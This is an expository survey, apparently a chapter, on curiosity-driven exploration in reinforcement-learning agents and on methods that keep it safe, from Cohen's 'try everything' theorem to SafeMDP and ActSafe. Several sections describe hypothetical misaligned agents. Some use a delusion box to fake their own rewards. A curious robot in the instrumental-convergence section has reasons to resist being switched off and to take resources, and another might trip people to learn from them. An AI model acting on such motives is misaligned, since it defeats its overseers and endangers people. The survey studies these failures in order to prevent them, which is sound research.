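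3. In the second world, the agent keeps passing up the best possible outcome, so it is not asymptotically optimal there. But the guarantee covers every computable world, so the supposition in step 1 must be false. The agent therefore tries everything it keeps getting the chance to try, and does so infinitely often.
4. If each try has at least a probability ε of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving n tries is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero. With a risk of 1% per try, the chance of survival is 37% after 100 tries and 0.004% after 1,000.

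The agent avoids being destroyed only if destruction becomes inaccessible, meaning it stops getting recognisable opportunities to destroy itself with at least some fixed probability. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its power to act before it could no longer destroy itself.

The theorem applies to any event that would appear in the agent's record of actions, observations and rewards, not only to the agent's destruction. If a robot's sensors would register a particular injury to a person, either that injury happens or the robot loses the ability to cause it. The paper's title mentions only harm to the agent, but the implication for people matters more for safety.

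Rewarding information gain does not stop an agent from trying everything. BayesExp and Inq, two of the known asymptotically optimal agents, use expected information gain to decide when to explore, and both try everything even if the No Heaven Assumption is false.

Ordinary robots have no such guarantee, so the theorem does not apply to them directly. It also puts no time limit on the destruction, which could take longer than any robot will last. A robot in a padded room where it cannot break anything satisfies the theorem from the start without being harmed. The evidence that simpler exploration drives are dangerous comes from experiments, such as the one in which agents rewarded for information gain kept dying in lava.

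### Weaker guarantees

An agent can avoid the theorem by giving up the guarantee. A Bayes-optimal agent plans for the highest expected reward under its current beliefs, so it may stop exploring if it expects further exploration to lower that reward. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one button always gives a reward of 0.5. A second button gives nothing at first, but may start giving a reward of 1 at some unknown time. The agent initially believes there is a 50% chance that the second button will never give a reward, and it discounts rewards by 10% per step.

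Trying the second button once at the start raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.59. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets no reward, the probability that it will ever give one drops to about 1%. Another try is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent stops trying, even though the button might start giving rewards the next day.

Such an agent's caution depends on its initial beliefs. In *AIXIjs*, Aslanides (2017) simulated an agent that began with a strong belief that the squares next to it were traps, although there were no traps. A trap would have taken away 5 points per step forever, while waiting took away 1, so the agent stayed in the corner for the whole simulation.

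When Cohen posted online about the paper *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a reader asked why not simply use Bayes-optimal agents. Cohen replied that almost every policy is Bayes-optimal for some set of starting beliefs, so an agent can be Bayes-optimal without balancing learning and safety well. Another reader objected that people don't need to test everything, because they can rely on the laws of physics not changing tomorrow. Cohen answered that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force a choice between forgoing knowledge and risking destruction. Weaker guarantees avoid the theorem, but someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

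### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which never explores by itself. It usually takes the action it expects to bring the most reward, but sometimes it hands control to a mentor and watches. It is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn more about the world and the mentor's habits by watching.

Mentee starts with finite uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn. Cohen and colleagues prove that its probability of handing control to the mentor falls to zero. If Mentee gives little weight to rewards beyond some fixed horizon, its performance also eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's.

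Mentee was tested in a ten-by-ten grid where each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap that deducted 30 points per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee scored higher than the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It handed control to the mentor on about 7% of steps. Mentee had a large advantage in a mentor who knew every trap, but a person guiding a robot through an unfamiliar building would not know every hazard.

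The guarantee does not make Mentee safe overall, because it can still enter a trap by taking an action it wrongly estimates to be best. Cohen and colleagues say it is better to let the mentor block dangerous actions if the mentor can recognise them as they come up. Mentee is meant for mentors who avoid danger by habit but cannot always recognise a dangerous plan.

### Deceiving its own sensors

Exploration can also go wrong without an accident. If a robot can change its own sensor readings, it may be able to collect reward without doing anything useful in the world. Ring and Orseau study this in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* with an imaginary device called a delusion box. The agent programs the box, which can alter every observation before it reaches the agent. A programmable screen in front of a robot's camera would be similar.

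Ring and Orseau argue that three kinds of idealised agent would use the box:

- An agent that seeks reward would program the box to show the maximum reward. If its average reward without the box is r̄, it would do so at the latest when it gives the box's existence a probability above 1/(2 − r̄). For an agent that averages half the maximum, this is 67%.
- An agent that seeks a particular goal would make the box show that it had reached the goal.
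- An agent that seeks to predict its observations correctly would make the box produce something predictable.

The fourth agent in their comparison is a knowledge-seeking agent, which Orseau designed in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* to explore its world as fully as possible without a teacher or an extrinsic reward. It considers every computable explanation of its experience and looks for observations that rule out as many as possible. It would learn nothing about the world behind the box from the box's output, which would also hide observations it could learn from. In Muehlhauser's (2013) interview, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau gave the intuition that knowledge, unlike reward, "cannot be faked by manipulating the environment", because the agent already knows whatever it would put there.

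Aslanides tested the reward seeker in a small grid experiment. One tile altered the agent so that everything it perceived afterwards gave maximal reward. The agent searched normally for a reward dispenser until the tile came within the six steps it could plan ahead, then went straight to the tile. After that, it had no reason to prefer any action over another.

The case for the knowledge seeker is less complete. Ring and Orseau present an argument rather than a proof, and *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) criticizes their arguments about the other three agents for the same lack of proof. Ring and Orseau claim only that a knowledge seeker that already knows how its environment works will not use the box consistently, though they expect a learning agent to behave similarly.

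Randomness is another weakness. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that the argument holds only if the box cannot generate every observation at random with equal probability. Orseau acknowledged in the interview that the original agent also has the noisy-television problem, which one could call self-delusion.

*Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) fixed this by rewarding the agent for expected information gain about which explanation is true. Aslanides compared this agent with two older ones that seek improbable observations. When a tile beside the starting point produced random noise, both older agents stayed to watch it, while the newer agent explored normally. In a maze without that tile, using a model that treated each square separately, the newer agent visited 99% of the reachable squares within 200 steps,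 compared with 87% and 73% for the older two.

Orseau and colleagues say that the improved agent also avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, much as a far-sighted curious robot stays off the plank while it has other things to learn. However, an agent can only avoid the traps it suspects.

Orseau's point that the agent already knows what it would put in the box holds only if the agent has unlimited computing power. A real robot could program the box to run a long calculation whose results it cannot foresee. It might then be rewarded for "discovering" its own program's output, as with the hidden random seed described earlier.

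### Survival and resources as means to knowledge

Ring and Orseau also consider a world that can rewrite the agent's code. The knowledge seeker then has to keep its code intact, or it may lose the ability to choose actions it can learn from. It becomes more timid, but they argue that it does not come to care only about survival, since it would learn nothing new by merely surviving.

This is an example of instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would find many of the same things useful. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) lists survival, resources, information and greater intelligence among the usual examples of such things. For a curious agent, information is the final goal and the others are ways to get more of it. *Artificial Agency Program* (2026), which favours building curious agents, says that curiosity "creates pressure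 for capability expansion", because an agent can be curious only about patterns it can sense, model or act on.

For a robot driven by curiosity alone, the argument has four premises:

1. The robot's reward depends on how much it learns over a long period.
2. A robot that is off cannot learn, and one with more energy, sensors or computing power can usually learn more.
3. The robot can predict these effects and act on its predictions.
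4. Nothing in its reward counts against resisting people or taking things they need.

If all four are true, the robot has a reason to prevent people from switching it off and to gather resources at their expense.

The first premise is false for many existing systems. Suppose a robot learns 1 bit per step and could double this rate by getting a second camera, which would take 20 steps during which it learns nothing. If it discounts later rewards by 1% per step, learning with one camera forever is worth 100 bits and getting the second camera is worth 164. At a discount of 10% per step, the values are 10 and 2.4 bits, so the robot would not get the second camera.

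The incentive also disappears if there is little left to learn. With the 1% discount and only 30 bits remaining, one camera is worth 26 bits and getting a second is worth 23. But a robot with nothing left to learn is not necessarily safe. In one of Aslanides's simulations, the information-gain agent moved at random once it had learned everything its model allowed, because every action then had the same value.

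The philosopher Dmitri Gallow has challenged the general form of the second premise. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Gallow found that an agent with randomly chosen desires would be biased towards keeping its options open, but would be no more likely than not to make choices that promote its own survival. This is a good objection to claims about all possible goals. It is weaker against claims about curiosity, which is far from a random desire because an agent must exist in order to learn.

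Whether the third premise holds depends on the robot's design. The robot dog looked only one action ahead, so it could not have planned to protect its power supply, but a robot that plans far ahead with a detailed world model might do so.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) gives a reason to doubt the fourth premise for most agents. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if certain to get away with it, because other people's welfare and the rule of law also matter to Thorstad. Showing that power is useful to an agent therefore does not show that the agent will pursue it, let alone to a catastrophic degree. Thorstad adds that language models already understand morality well enough to reject absurd ways of reaching a goal.

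These replies work best for agents with several values. A robot whose only reward is information gain has no other values to restrain it and has not learned about morality from human writing, so the fourth premise is true of the agents this section discusses. Even then, the argument establishes only that the robot has a motive, not that it has the ability to act on it in a dangerous way. A robot vacuum with this motive might hide from its owner but could hardly do anything catastrophic.

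*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) makes the stronger claim that a drive to reduce uncertainty and keep options open can produce power-seeking directly, not only as a means to reward. It bases this on interpreting one term in the formula for a theoretical agent as a form of empowerment. But reducing uncertainty and keeping options open can favour opposite actions, as they do at the plank, so the result applies more to empowerment than to curiosity.

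### People as objects of study

Some people, including Elon Musk, have argued that curiosity would make an AI protect humanity. Musk proposed this as a safety strategy when he launched his AI company xAI in 2023. In a talk that Fortune (2023) reported that July, he said that to a superintelligence "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity", and that all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined were probably less interesting than humanity. He also preferred curiosity to programming an AI with moral rules, because someone would have to choose whose morality to use.

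The mathematics of these drives gives some support to the idea that a curious agent would have a reason not to destroy people. People are complicated, and an agent that destroyed them would lose everything it could still have learned from them.

But by this reasoning, an agent should preserve a source of information only while that source is worth more than the alternatives, and it has little reason to protect individuals. If eight billion people can teach it roughly the same things, losing one of them barely reduces what it can learn. Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) compares people in this position to fruit flies, which interest many scientists but rarely benefit from it. An AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. It might also decide that simulating people would take fewer resources than leaving society intact to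 learn about them.

A drive for information gain can favour harmful experiments. Suppose a robot is 99% sure that a person will take a cup it offers, but has no idea whether the person would fall if it tripped them. If one try would settle each question, the expected gain is 0.08 bits from offering the cup and 1 bit from tripping the person. People avoid hurting each other, so a robot that learns from everyday life will have seen few injuries, and injuries may be among the things it has most to learn about.

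Jürgen Schmidhuber also expects intelligent machines to take an interest in people, but only for a time. In The Hindu's *AIs won’t really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), he said that AIs would be "super interested in us" until they understood life and civilisation. He said they would later be more interested in other AIs and would move into space, where there is far more sunlight. This fits his theory, since an agent rewarded for compression progress gets no reward from a pattern it has fully learned.

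He therefore thought people would survive mostly because the machines would have little to do with them. He pointed out that people are smarter than frogs and have no wish to exterminate them. But he acknowledged that humans have accidentally wiped out many species, including some they never knew existed. A machine that lost interest in people could still use land or energy that people need.

Both men were making predictions about machines far more capable than any robot in the experiments described so far, and neither proposed a way to test them. When asked whether AI could learn ethics, Schmidhuber compared it to raising children, whom adults let explore but punish for burning ants with a lens.

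## Adding penalties and cost budgets to an intrinsic reward

The machine equivalent of punishing a child for burning ants is to subtract a penalty from the robot's reward whenever it does harm:

r = r_int − w c.

Here c is the cost of what just happened, for example 1 for a break and 0 otherwise, and w is a fixed weight. A robot that looks one step ahead takes a risk if the intrinsic reward it expects, g, exceeds w times the chance of a break, so it accepts any chance of a break below g/w.

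With w = 2, the robot accepts a risk of up to 50% to gain 1 bit, but only 0.5% to gain 0.01 bits. Information gain is usually largest when the robot knows least, so under a fixed penalty it accepts the most risk at the start, when it is also worst at judging risks. Raising w to 100 lowers the accepted risk for 1 bit to 1%. But once the gains shrink to 0.01 bits, the robot accepts a risk of only 0.01%, and it may give up on most of what it still has to learn.

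Some methods rescale the intrinsic reward so that its typical size stays the same, as Houthooft and colleagues did for information gain. With this rescaling, a robot would accept as much risk for a trivial discovery late in training as for a major one at the start.

### A budget instead of a fixed penalty

A designer can instead state how much harm is acceptable and let the algorithm find the weight. The standard form for this is the constrained Markov decision process, a decision problem with a reward to maximise and a separate cost that must stay within a budget d:

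maximise E[ Σ γᵗ r_t ] subject to E[ Σ γᵗ c_t ] ≤ d.

Here r_t and c_t are the reward and the cost at step t, and γ is the discount factor. Call the two expected totals J_r and J_c. Many algorithms turn the problem into an ordinary one with a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which acts as a price per unit of cost. The agent looks for the policy that maximises

J_r − λ (J_c − d),

and the algorithm then updates the price:

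λ ← max(0, λ + η (J_c − d)),

where η sets how fast the price moves. The price rises while the robot is over budget and falls while it is under.

Suppose the robot meets a new plank in every episode, again equally likely to be sound or rotten, and engineers repair the robot after each fall. Stepping on the plank gives 1 bit of information and has an expected cost of 0.5. The budget is 0.1 per episode. If the robot steps on the plank in a share q of episodes, its expected cost per episode is 0.5q, so the budget limits q to 0.2. At that limit, the robot learns 0.2 bits per episode on average.

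With a penalty weight of λ, stepping on the plank is worth 1 − 0.5λ. The robot always steps on it when λ is below 2 and never does when λ is above 2. At exactly 2 it has no preference, so it can step on 20% of the planks, which uses up the budget. This weight of 2 is also the number of bits gained per unit of extra budget, so raising the budget from 0.1 to 0.11 would let the robot learn another 0.02 bits per episode.

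The algorithm has to find this price by trial. Suppose the price starts at zero and η is 0.5. At first the robot steps on every plank, which puts its expected cost 0.4 over budget, so the price rises by 0.2 per episode and reaches 2 after ten episodes. During those episodes the robot breaks about five times, although the budget allows one break. After that, the price rises by 0.2 for each plank the robot steps on and falls by 0.05 for each one it leaves alone, so on average the robot steps on one plank in five.

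A self-adjusting penalty solves the problem of shrinking rewards, but it can also keep the robot taking risks for very little information. If each plank revealed only 0.01 bits, the penalty would drop to 0.02 and the robot would step on just as many planks, breaking as often as before for a hundredth of the knowledge. A designer can prevent this by keeping a fixed penalty alongside the budget, so that the robot leaves the budget unused when there is little to learn.

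### What an average allows

Even with the right penalty, one episode in ten ends in a break. The constraint applies to the average, so it guarantees nothing about any particular episode. Over 100 episodes, the expected number of breaks is ten, and there is a 42% chance of more. The average also doesn't show how bad the worst case is. An accident 100 times as bad as a break, happening once in 1,000 episodes, would use up the same budget.

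Designers can set other kinds of limit. The table shows how often each would let the robot step on the plank.

| Limit | Share of planks stepped on | Expected breaks per 1,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of at most 0.1 per episode | 20% | 100 |
| At most a 1% chance of a break in any episode | 2% | 10 |
| At most a 10% chance of any break in 100 episodes | 0.2% | 1 |
| No action with more than a 10% chance of a break | 0% | 0 |

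Part of the difference comes from the numbers chosen. An episode limit of 10% would allow the same 20% of planks as the expected-cost budget, because every break in this example has the same cost. When costs vary, a limit on the chance of an accident does not account for how severe the accident is.

The limit on single actions rules out the plank, but small risks can still add up. An action with a 5% chance of breaking the robot would pass, and a robot that took it 20 times would have a 64% chance of breaking at least once. A limit of zero at every step would avoid this, but a robot that is still learning can rarely be certain an action carries no risk.

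### Exploring without a task, within a budget

Huang, Yang and Liang (2022), in *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL*, worked out how much a cost limit slows exploration. Their agent first explores without any task reward. It must then use what it learned to plan for any task it is given, under a cost limit that may differ from the one during exploration. The agent knows the cost function in advance and has a baseline policy whose expected cost is below the limit by a known margin, κ.

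The method, called SWEET, works as follows:

1. The agent follows the baseline policy until its world model can predict that policy's cost accurately enough.
2. It then estimates the cost of other policies and adds a margin for errors in the model. It considers only policies for which the sum is within the limit.
3. Among those, it follows the policy whose results its model is least certain about, updates the model, and repeats until little uncertainty remains.

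If the cost limit is 0.1, a policy with an estimated cost of 0.05 and an error margin of 0.08 is excluded, because its cost could be as high as 0.13. Once more data has cut the margin to 0.04, the policy is allowed. In a version of the method for worlds with too many states to list, the agent also takes some actions at random. That version lowers the limit beforehand by the most that these actions could add to the cost.

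Huang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode of exploration. Most earlier work used a looser limit on the cumulative expected cost. The "high probability" is the probability that the model's error margins are right. Accidents can still happen, because the limit applies only to the expected cost. If breaking the robot has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.1, a policy that breaks it in one episode in ten would still be acceptable.

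The title's "nearly no additional" also needs some care. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of episodes needed without a cost limit is at most about HS²A/ε², where H is the number of steps per episode, S the number of states, A the number of actions, and ε how far the final policy may fall short of the best. With a limit on exploration only, it is at most about

(HS²A/Δ²) × (1/ε² + 1/κ²),

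where Δ is the gap between the limit and the lowest expected cost that any policy can achieve. The dependence on ε is the same as before. In the plank example, however, the robot can avoid all cost by staying off, so Δ is 0.1 and 1/Δ² multiplies the bound by 100. A new cost limit for the later task can add another factor of this kind. These are upper bounds, so the actual delay may be much smaller.

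### Keeping curiosity from spoiling the task

Several other methods put a constraint on curiosity, but what they protect is the robot's score on its task. In Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), which Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, the agent maximises task reward plus curiosity, on the condition that it earns as much task reward as the best policy for the task alone. With a multiplier α, its reward becomes

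(1 + α) r_ext + r_int.

Nobody knows the best task score in advance, so the method trains a second policy on task reward alone for comparison. When the curious policy does worse at the task than the second, α rises, which reduces the weight on curiosity, and when it does better, α falls. Each policy learns from the other's experience, which reduces the data needed but relies on the two behaving similarly.

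In a small test world, the agent earned task reward at the top of the map, and the bottom corridor stayed novel because its objects changed position every episode. An agent using Random Network Distillation with a fixed weight got distracted by the corridor and did worse than an agent without curiosity. EIPO did better than both. Its α fell for about the first 500,000 steps, before the agent had found the task reward, and rose after about a million.

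Chen and colleagues also estimated how likely one method was to outscore another across 61 Atari games. Random Network Distillation with one fixed weight for all games had a 49% chance of beating an agent without curiosity, while EIPO had a 65% chance. Choosing a fixed weight for each game did not close the gap in the games they tested. A weight that made the two rewards about equal in size helped greatly in James Bond but hurt performance in Yars' Revenge. EIPO's advantage was less consistent when the drive was the Intrinsic Curiosity Module.

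*Constrained Intrinsic Motivation for Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2024) trains an agent to maximise curiosity as long as its task score is at least as high as its best score in any earlier round of training. The weight on curiosity is 1/λ, up to a maximum of 1, and λ rises when the score repeatedly falls short. If λ rises from 2 to 4, for example, the weight drops from 0.5 to 0.25. In four simulated tasks with rare rewards, a constant weight of 1 gave average scores of 0.27, 0.74, 0.18 and 0.01. The adaptive weight gave 0.97 in one task and 1 in the other three. An earlier paper, *CIM* (2022), also restricted curiosity to aspects of the world related to the task.

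The word "constrained" can mislead here, because Zheng and colleagues also use it for a second method, in which a simulated robot learns skills without any task. That constraint makes the robot's movement match its selected skill, which makes the robot travel further. With this method, a simulated ant covered 1,042 squares of 2.5 by 2.5 metres, compared with 697 for the next best method.

Neither EIPO nor the adaptive weight restrains curiosity much at the start. Before the agent has earned any task reward, it has no score to fall short of, so it can explore freely. A physical robot is likely to do much of its damage in this period.

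### Bonuses that cancel out

Another approach is to design the curiosity reward so that it cannot change which policy is best for the task. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, recall a bicycle-riding robot that earned a reward for moving towards a goal and learned to ride in small circles. The classic remedy is to give each state s a potential Φ(s) and pay the agent the change in potential:

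F = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

Moving away from the goal then costs about as much as moving closer earned, so riding in circles no longer pays.

Curiosity rewards depend on the agent's whole history, so they do not fit this formula directly. Forbes and colleagues solve this by giving the rewards as usual and subtracting them all at the last step of the episode, with a correction for discounting. Suppose an agent with a discount of 10% per step earns curiosity rewards of 1 and 0.5 in the first two steps of a three-step episode. The deduction at the third step is 1/0.9² + 0.5/0.9 = 1.79. Discounted by two steps, this is 1.45 at the start, which equals the discounted sum of the two rewards, 1 + 0.9 × 0.5.

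The proof requires that each reward not depend on actions the agent takes later. The Intrinsic Curiosity Module and Random Network Distillation meet this requirement. Forbes and colleagues say empowerment does not, because the reward for a state depends partly on future actions. That objection applies to versions that estimate empowerment from the agent's later actions, but it may not apply to the original definition, which does not depend on the agent's policy.

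They tested the idea in a small grid world where the agent had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Agents without a bonus for visiting new squares never learned the task, but the bonus also encouraged agents to take extra steps. At the highest bonus setting, trained agents with the ordinary bonus averaged 62 steps. Taking the bonus back at the end of the episode reduced the average to 51, and taking each reward back ten steps later reduced it to 38. The end-of-episode method worked only after they subtracted the average bonus from each reward.

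Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* that this approach fails in long episodes. With a discount of 1% per step, cancelling a reward from the first step of a 1,000-step episode requires a final deduction about 23,000 times as large as the reward. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents with the end-of-episode deduction never scored a point. Cancelling each reward one step later worked better, but still less well than ordinary Random Network Distillation. Agents whose bonus faded to zero by the middle of training did well at first, but their scores fell as the bonus neared zero and never recovered.

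Their replacement, ADOPS, estimates future task reward and future curiosity reward separately. It changes the bonus only where curiosity would reverse whether an action is rated better or worse than the current policy on the task. A version that phased in this correction during training scored significantly higher than ordinary Random Network Distillation, with 20 runs of each. The researchers phased it in because the estimates are poor early in training, so this method also restrains curiosity least when the agent is new to its environment.

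Cancelling bonuses could still be useful for safety. If the task reward includes a penalty for breaks, curiosity cannot outweigh that penalty in the best policy, however small the penalty is. At the plank, a penalty of 0.01 would be enough, because the 1 bit the robot earned would later be deducted. But the robot still seeks the bonus during training. The deduction comes at the end of the episode partly to keep the agent from discovering too soon that the bonus is worthless. If curiosity is the robot's only reward, cancelling it leaves the robot no reason to prefer one policy over another.

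### Someone has to write down the cost

All of these methods depend on a person to define harm. A penalty needs a cost function and a weight, and a budget needs a cost function and a limit. EIPO, Constrained Intrinsic Motivation and the cancelling bonuses protect the task reward, so a robot can satisfy all three and still knock over a vase on its way to the goal, unless the task reward accounts for the vase.

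The cost is easy to define for the plank, because the robot breaking is a single event that engineers can recognise. In a kitchen, someone would have to decide whether a scratched table counts, how many scratches are as bad as a burnt hand, and which sensor readings indicate either. This is the case-by-case specification that Salge and Polani wanted to avoid. If the cost is calculated from the robot's own camera images, the robot may be able to lower it by looking away, which would be a simple kind of delusion box.

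Huang and colleagues point out that engineers often already have a policy they trust, such as a rule-based driving system, or can train one by imitating experts. The robot can start safely from that policy, but checking that the policy stays within the limit still requires a cost function.

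## Exploring only where safety can be shown

Most of the methods above learn what causes harm by causing harm, so much of the damage comes early. SWEET is an exception, part of a line of work in which the robot tries only what its current knowledge shows to be safe and uses the results to extend the range of things it may try.

Suppose a robot is exploring an old floor. The boards need a strength of at least 6 to carry it, and an engineer knows that the strength changes by at most 2 units per metre. The robot measures a strength of 10 where it stands. Two metres away, the strength must be at least 10 − 2 × 2 = 6, so the robot can safely go anywhere within that distance. It walks to the edge of this safe area and measures 9, so it can safely go up to 1.5 metres from there. If it had measured 6, the safe area would not have grown, and the robot would have had to try another part of the edge.

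Measurement errors shrink the area that the robot can show to be safe. If a reading of 10 could be wrong by 3, the robot has to assume a strength of 7, which is enough to show that only the next half metre is safe. Averaging nine readings reduces the error to about 1 and extends that distance to 1.5 metres. The robot can therefore expand the area it can safely explore by taking more readings where it stands.

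Some safe places will remain out of reach. If a strip of rotten boards runs across the room, no measurement on the robot's side can show that the boards beyond the strip are sound.

### SafeOpt and SafeMDP

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, turned this reasoning into an algorithm called SafeOpt. A new option x′ counts as safe if the agent already knows a safe option x for which

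ℓ(x) − L d(x, x′) ≥ h.

Here ℓ(x) is the lowest plausible value at x, L is the most the value can change per unit of distance, d is the distance between the options, and h is the threshold. A Gaussian process supplies ℓ(x). In one application, the options were patterns of electrical stimulation for patients with spinal cord injuries rather than places, and the threshold served to rule out painful ones.

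SafeOpt chooses each test from the safe options that might be the best and those that might enlarge the safe set if the result is as good as it plausibly could be. It picks the option whose result is most uncertain. Sui and colleagues prove that, with high probability, it never tests an unsafe option, and that after a limited number of tests it finds one almost as good as the best it can safely reach. Berkenkamp (2016) extended the method to several safety constraints at once so that engineers could tune a controller on a real robot, with early tests on a quadrotor.

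SafeOpt can jump from any option to any other, but a robot has to travel through the states in between. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) therefore introduces SafeMDP, an algorithm that adds two conditions. The robot must be able to reach a new state through safe states, and it must have a safe way back. The second condition keeps it out of traps, such as a pit with a safe floor but walls too steep to climb.

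Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP with a simulated rover on a real map of a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30°, but the algorithm used a limit of 25° as a safety margin. One corner held a crater that the rover could enter but not leave. SafeMDP stayed out of the crater and explored more than 80% of the area it could safely reach.

Each part of the method proved necessary. Without the check for a way back, the rover soon got stuck. With that check but no limit on slopes, it crossed the rim of the crater and eventually attempted an unsafe move. With both the check and the limit, but no preference for places that could enlarge the safe set, it stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area in the same number of steps.

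### Optimism about learning, pessimism about cost

SafeMDP assumes that the robot knows where every move will take it and is uncertain only about the terrain. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. Its agent has to learn how its actions affect the world, and its safe set contains policies instead of places. The set begins with at least one policy known to be safe, perhaps from a simulator or recorded demonstrations. The agent also has a cost function and a cost budget for each episode, as in a constrained Markov decision process.

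At any time, the agent's data fit a range of plausible models of the world. To decide whether a policy is allowed, ActSafe pessimistically uses the plausible model under which the policy would be least safe. It then chooses among the allowed policies optimistically, using the plausible model under which each would lead through the most unfamiliar situations.

Suppose a robot has to cross a room with a wet patch on the floor, and its budget is 1.

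| Route | Plausible cost | Uncertainty along the way |
|---|---|---|
| Dry floor | 0 to 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Edge of the wet patch | 0.2 to 0.8 | 1 |
| Middle of the wet patch | 0.3 to 3 | 2 |

OPAX, which is equally optimistic but has no cost limit, would drive through the middle. ActSafe would take the edge, where the robot can learn how its wheels slip on a wet floor. If this narrows the plausible cost of the middle to between 0.4 and 0.9, the robot may go there next.

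In the theoretical version, a policy can also join the safe set by resembling one already in it. ActSafe takes the known policy's worst plausible cost and adds the largest extra cost that the difference between the two policies could cause. It allows the new policy if the sum is within the budget. This applies the floor rule to policies instead of positions.

ActSafe works in two stages. For a fixed number of episodes, it explores to enlarge the safe set, without using the task reward. It then optimizes the task reward, still using only policies that it can show to be safe.

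The theorem behind the method makes four assumptions:

1. The world's dynamics and the cost function have known limits on how fast they can change.
2. The randomness in the world follows a normal distribution.
3. The true dynamics are as smooth as the designer's Gaussian process assumes.
4. At least one starting policy is safe.

As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost then stays within the budget in every episode. After enough exploration, the agent also finds a policy almost as good as the best one it can reach by expanding the safe set a given number of times.

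The bound on the number of episodes needed can be very large. It grows at least with the sixth power of an episode's length, so doubling the length multiplies it by 64 or more. As with SWEET, this is an upper limit, and the experiments needed far fewer episodes.

### Why information gain serves safety here

Information gain alone does not reliably keep a robot safe, but within a safe set of policies it helps enlarge that set. ActSafe excludes a policy when its worst plausible cost is too high. Learning about the world narrows the range of plausible costs, which lets the robot show that more policies are safe.

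Rewarding surprise would not have this effect, because watching coin tosses would not change the plausible cost of crossing the wet patch. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* makes the connection explicit by testing whichever safe settings are most informative. Its method works directly from the Gaussian process, so the designer need not supply a separate value for L.

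Salge and Polani did not specify in their remark how curiosity might be protective. A plausible answer is that it gives engineers less reason to loosen the cost limit. The limit itself provides the protection, and curiosity makes it less restrictive over time.

The plank stays off limits because it is rotten in the worst plausible case. The robot could cross it only after a safe action, such as pressing on the plank with an arm from solid ground, showed that it was sound. SafeOpt looks for measurements like this that could enlarge the safe set. ActSafe rewards uncertainty about the dynamics in general, so a robot using it might first spend a long time studying a harmless machine in the corner.

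### What caution cost in the tests

As and colleagues first tested ActSafe with Gaussian processes on two simulated systems, a pendulum that must not swing too fast and a cart that must stay near the middle of its track while balancing a pole. Each agent explored for ten episodes and then had to plan how to swing the pendulum or pole upright. ActSafe stayed within these limits while exploring, but OPAX and a version of ActSafe that used average instead of worst-case predictions did not. ActSafe earned a lower task reward than either of them.

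For camera images, As and colleagues used an ensemble of world models. The disagreement between the models serves as the intrinsic reward, and is also multiplied by a factor λ and added to the predicted cost. Suppose a policy has a predicted cost of 15, the disagreement is 4 and the budget is 25. The policy is allowed if λ is 2, because the total is 23, but not if λ is 3, because the total is 27. As and colleagues treated λ as a setting to tune, so the theorem does not guarantee that this version is safe.

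A neural network with random starting weights cannot predict which actions are safe. Every agent therefore had a warm-up of 200,000 steps, 4% of the 5 million training steps, in which it collected data and violations did not count. On a real robot taking ten steps per second, the warm-up would last five and a half hours, and someone would have to make it safe by other means.

The main tests used Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot reaches a goal, presses a button or pushes a box while avoiding hazards. Each 1,000-step episode had a cost limit of 25. After the warm-up, ActSafe broke this limit much less than the competing methods on every task. It earned slightly less reward than LAMBDA, an earlier method that incurred far higher costs.

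Intrinsic reward made the most difference when task rewards were rare. In three Safety Gym tasks modified to make rewards rare, ActSafe did much better than a version that explored only for task reward, though it exceeded the cost limit once. In a cart-and-pole task with rare rewards, ActSafe learned enough in 1 million steps of exploration, while OPAX needed 1.25 million because it also explored the unsafe region.

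Caution therefore reduced reward somewhat in several tasks and sped up exploration in one. The ActSafe tests all ran in simulation. In one, a humanoid walked between poles, and ActSafe incurred far fewer violations than OPAX with a similar task reward.

### A cautious policy to fall back on

ActSafe's first stage is exploration that may have little to do with the task. SOOPER, the method in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026), combines the two stages. The agent maximises task reward plus a bonus for uncertainty from the start, and it can fall back on a cautious policy.

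Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and then following the cautious policy. If the total is below the budget, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, it switches to the cautious policy. For example, if the budget is 10 and the agent has already used 4, it may take an action with an estimate of 5 but not one with an estimate of 7.

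The agent practises in its world model, where an episode ends as soon as this switch would happen. It then receives a low estimate of the reward that the cautious policy would have earned from there. The agent therefore learns to avoid the switch if it can earn more that way. In two simulated tasks, a version without these early endings kept incurring high costs.

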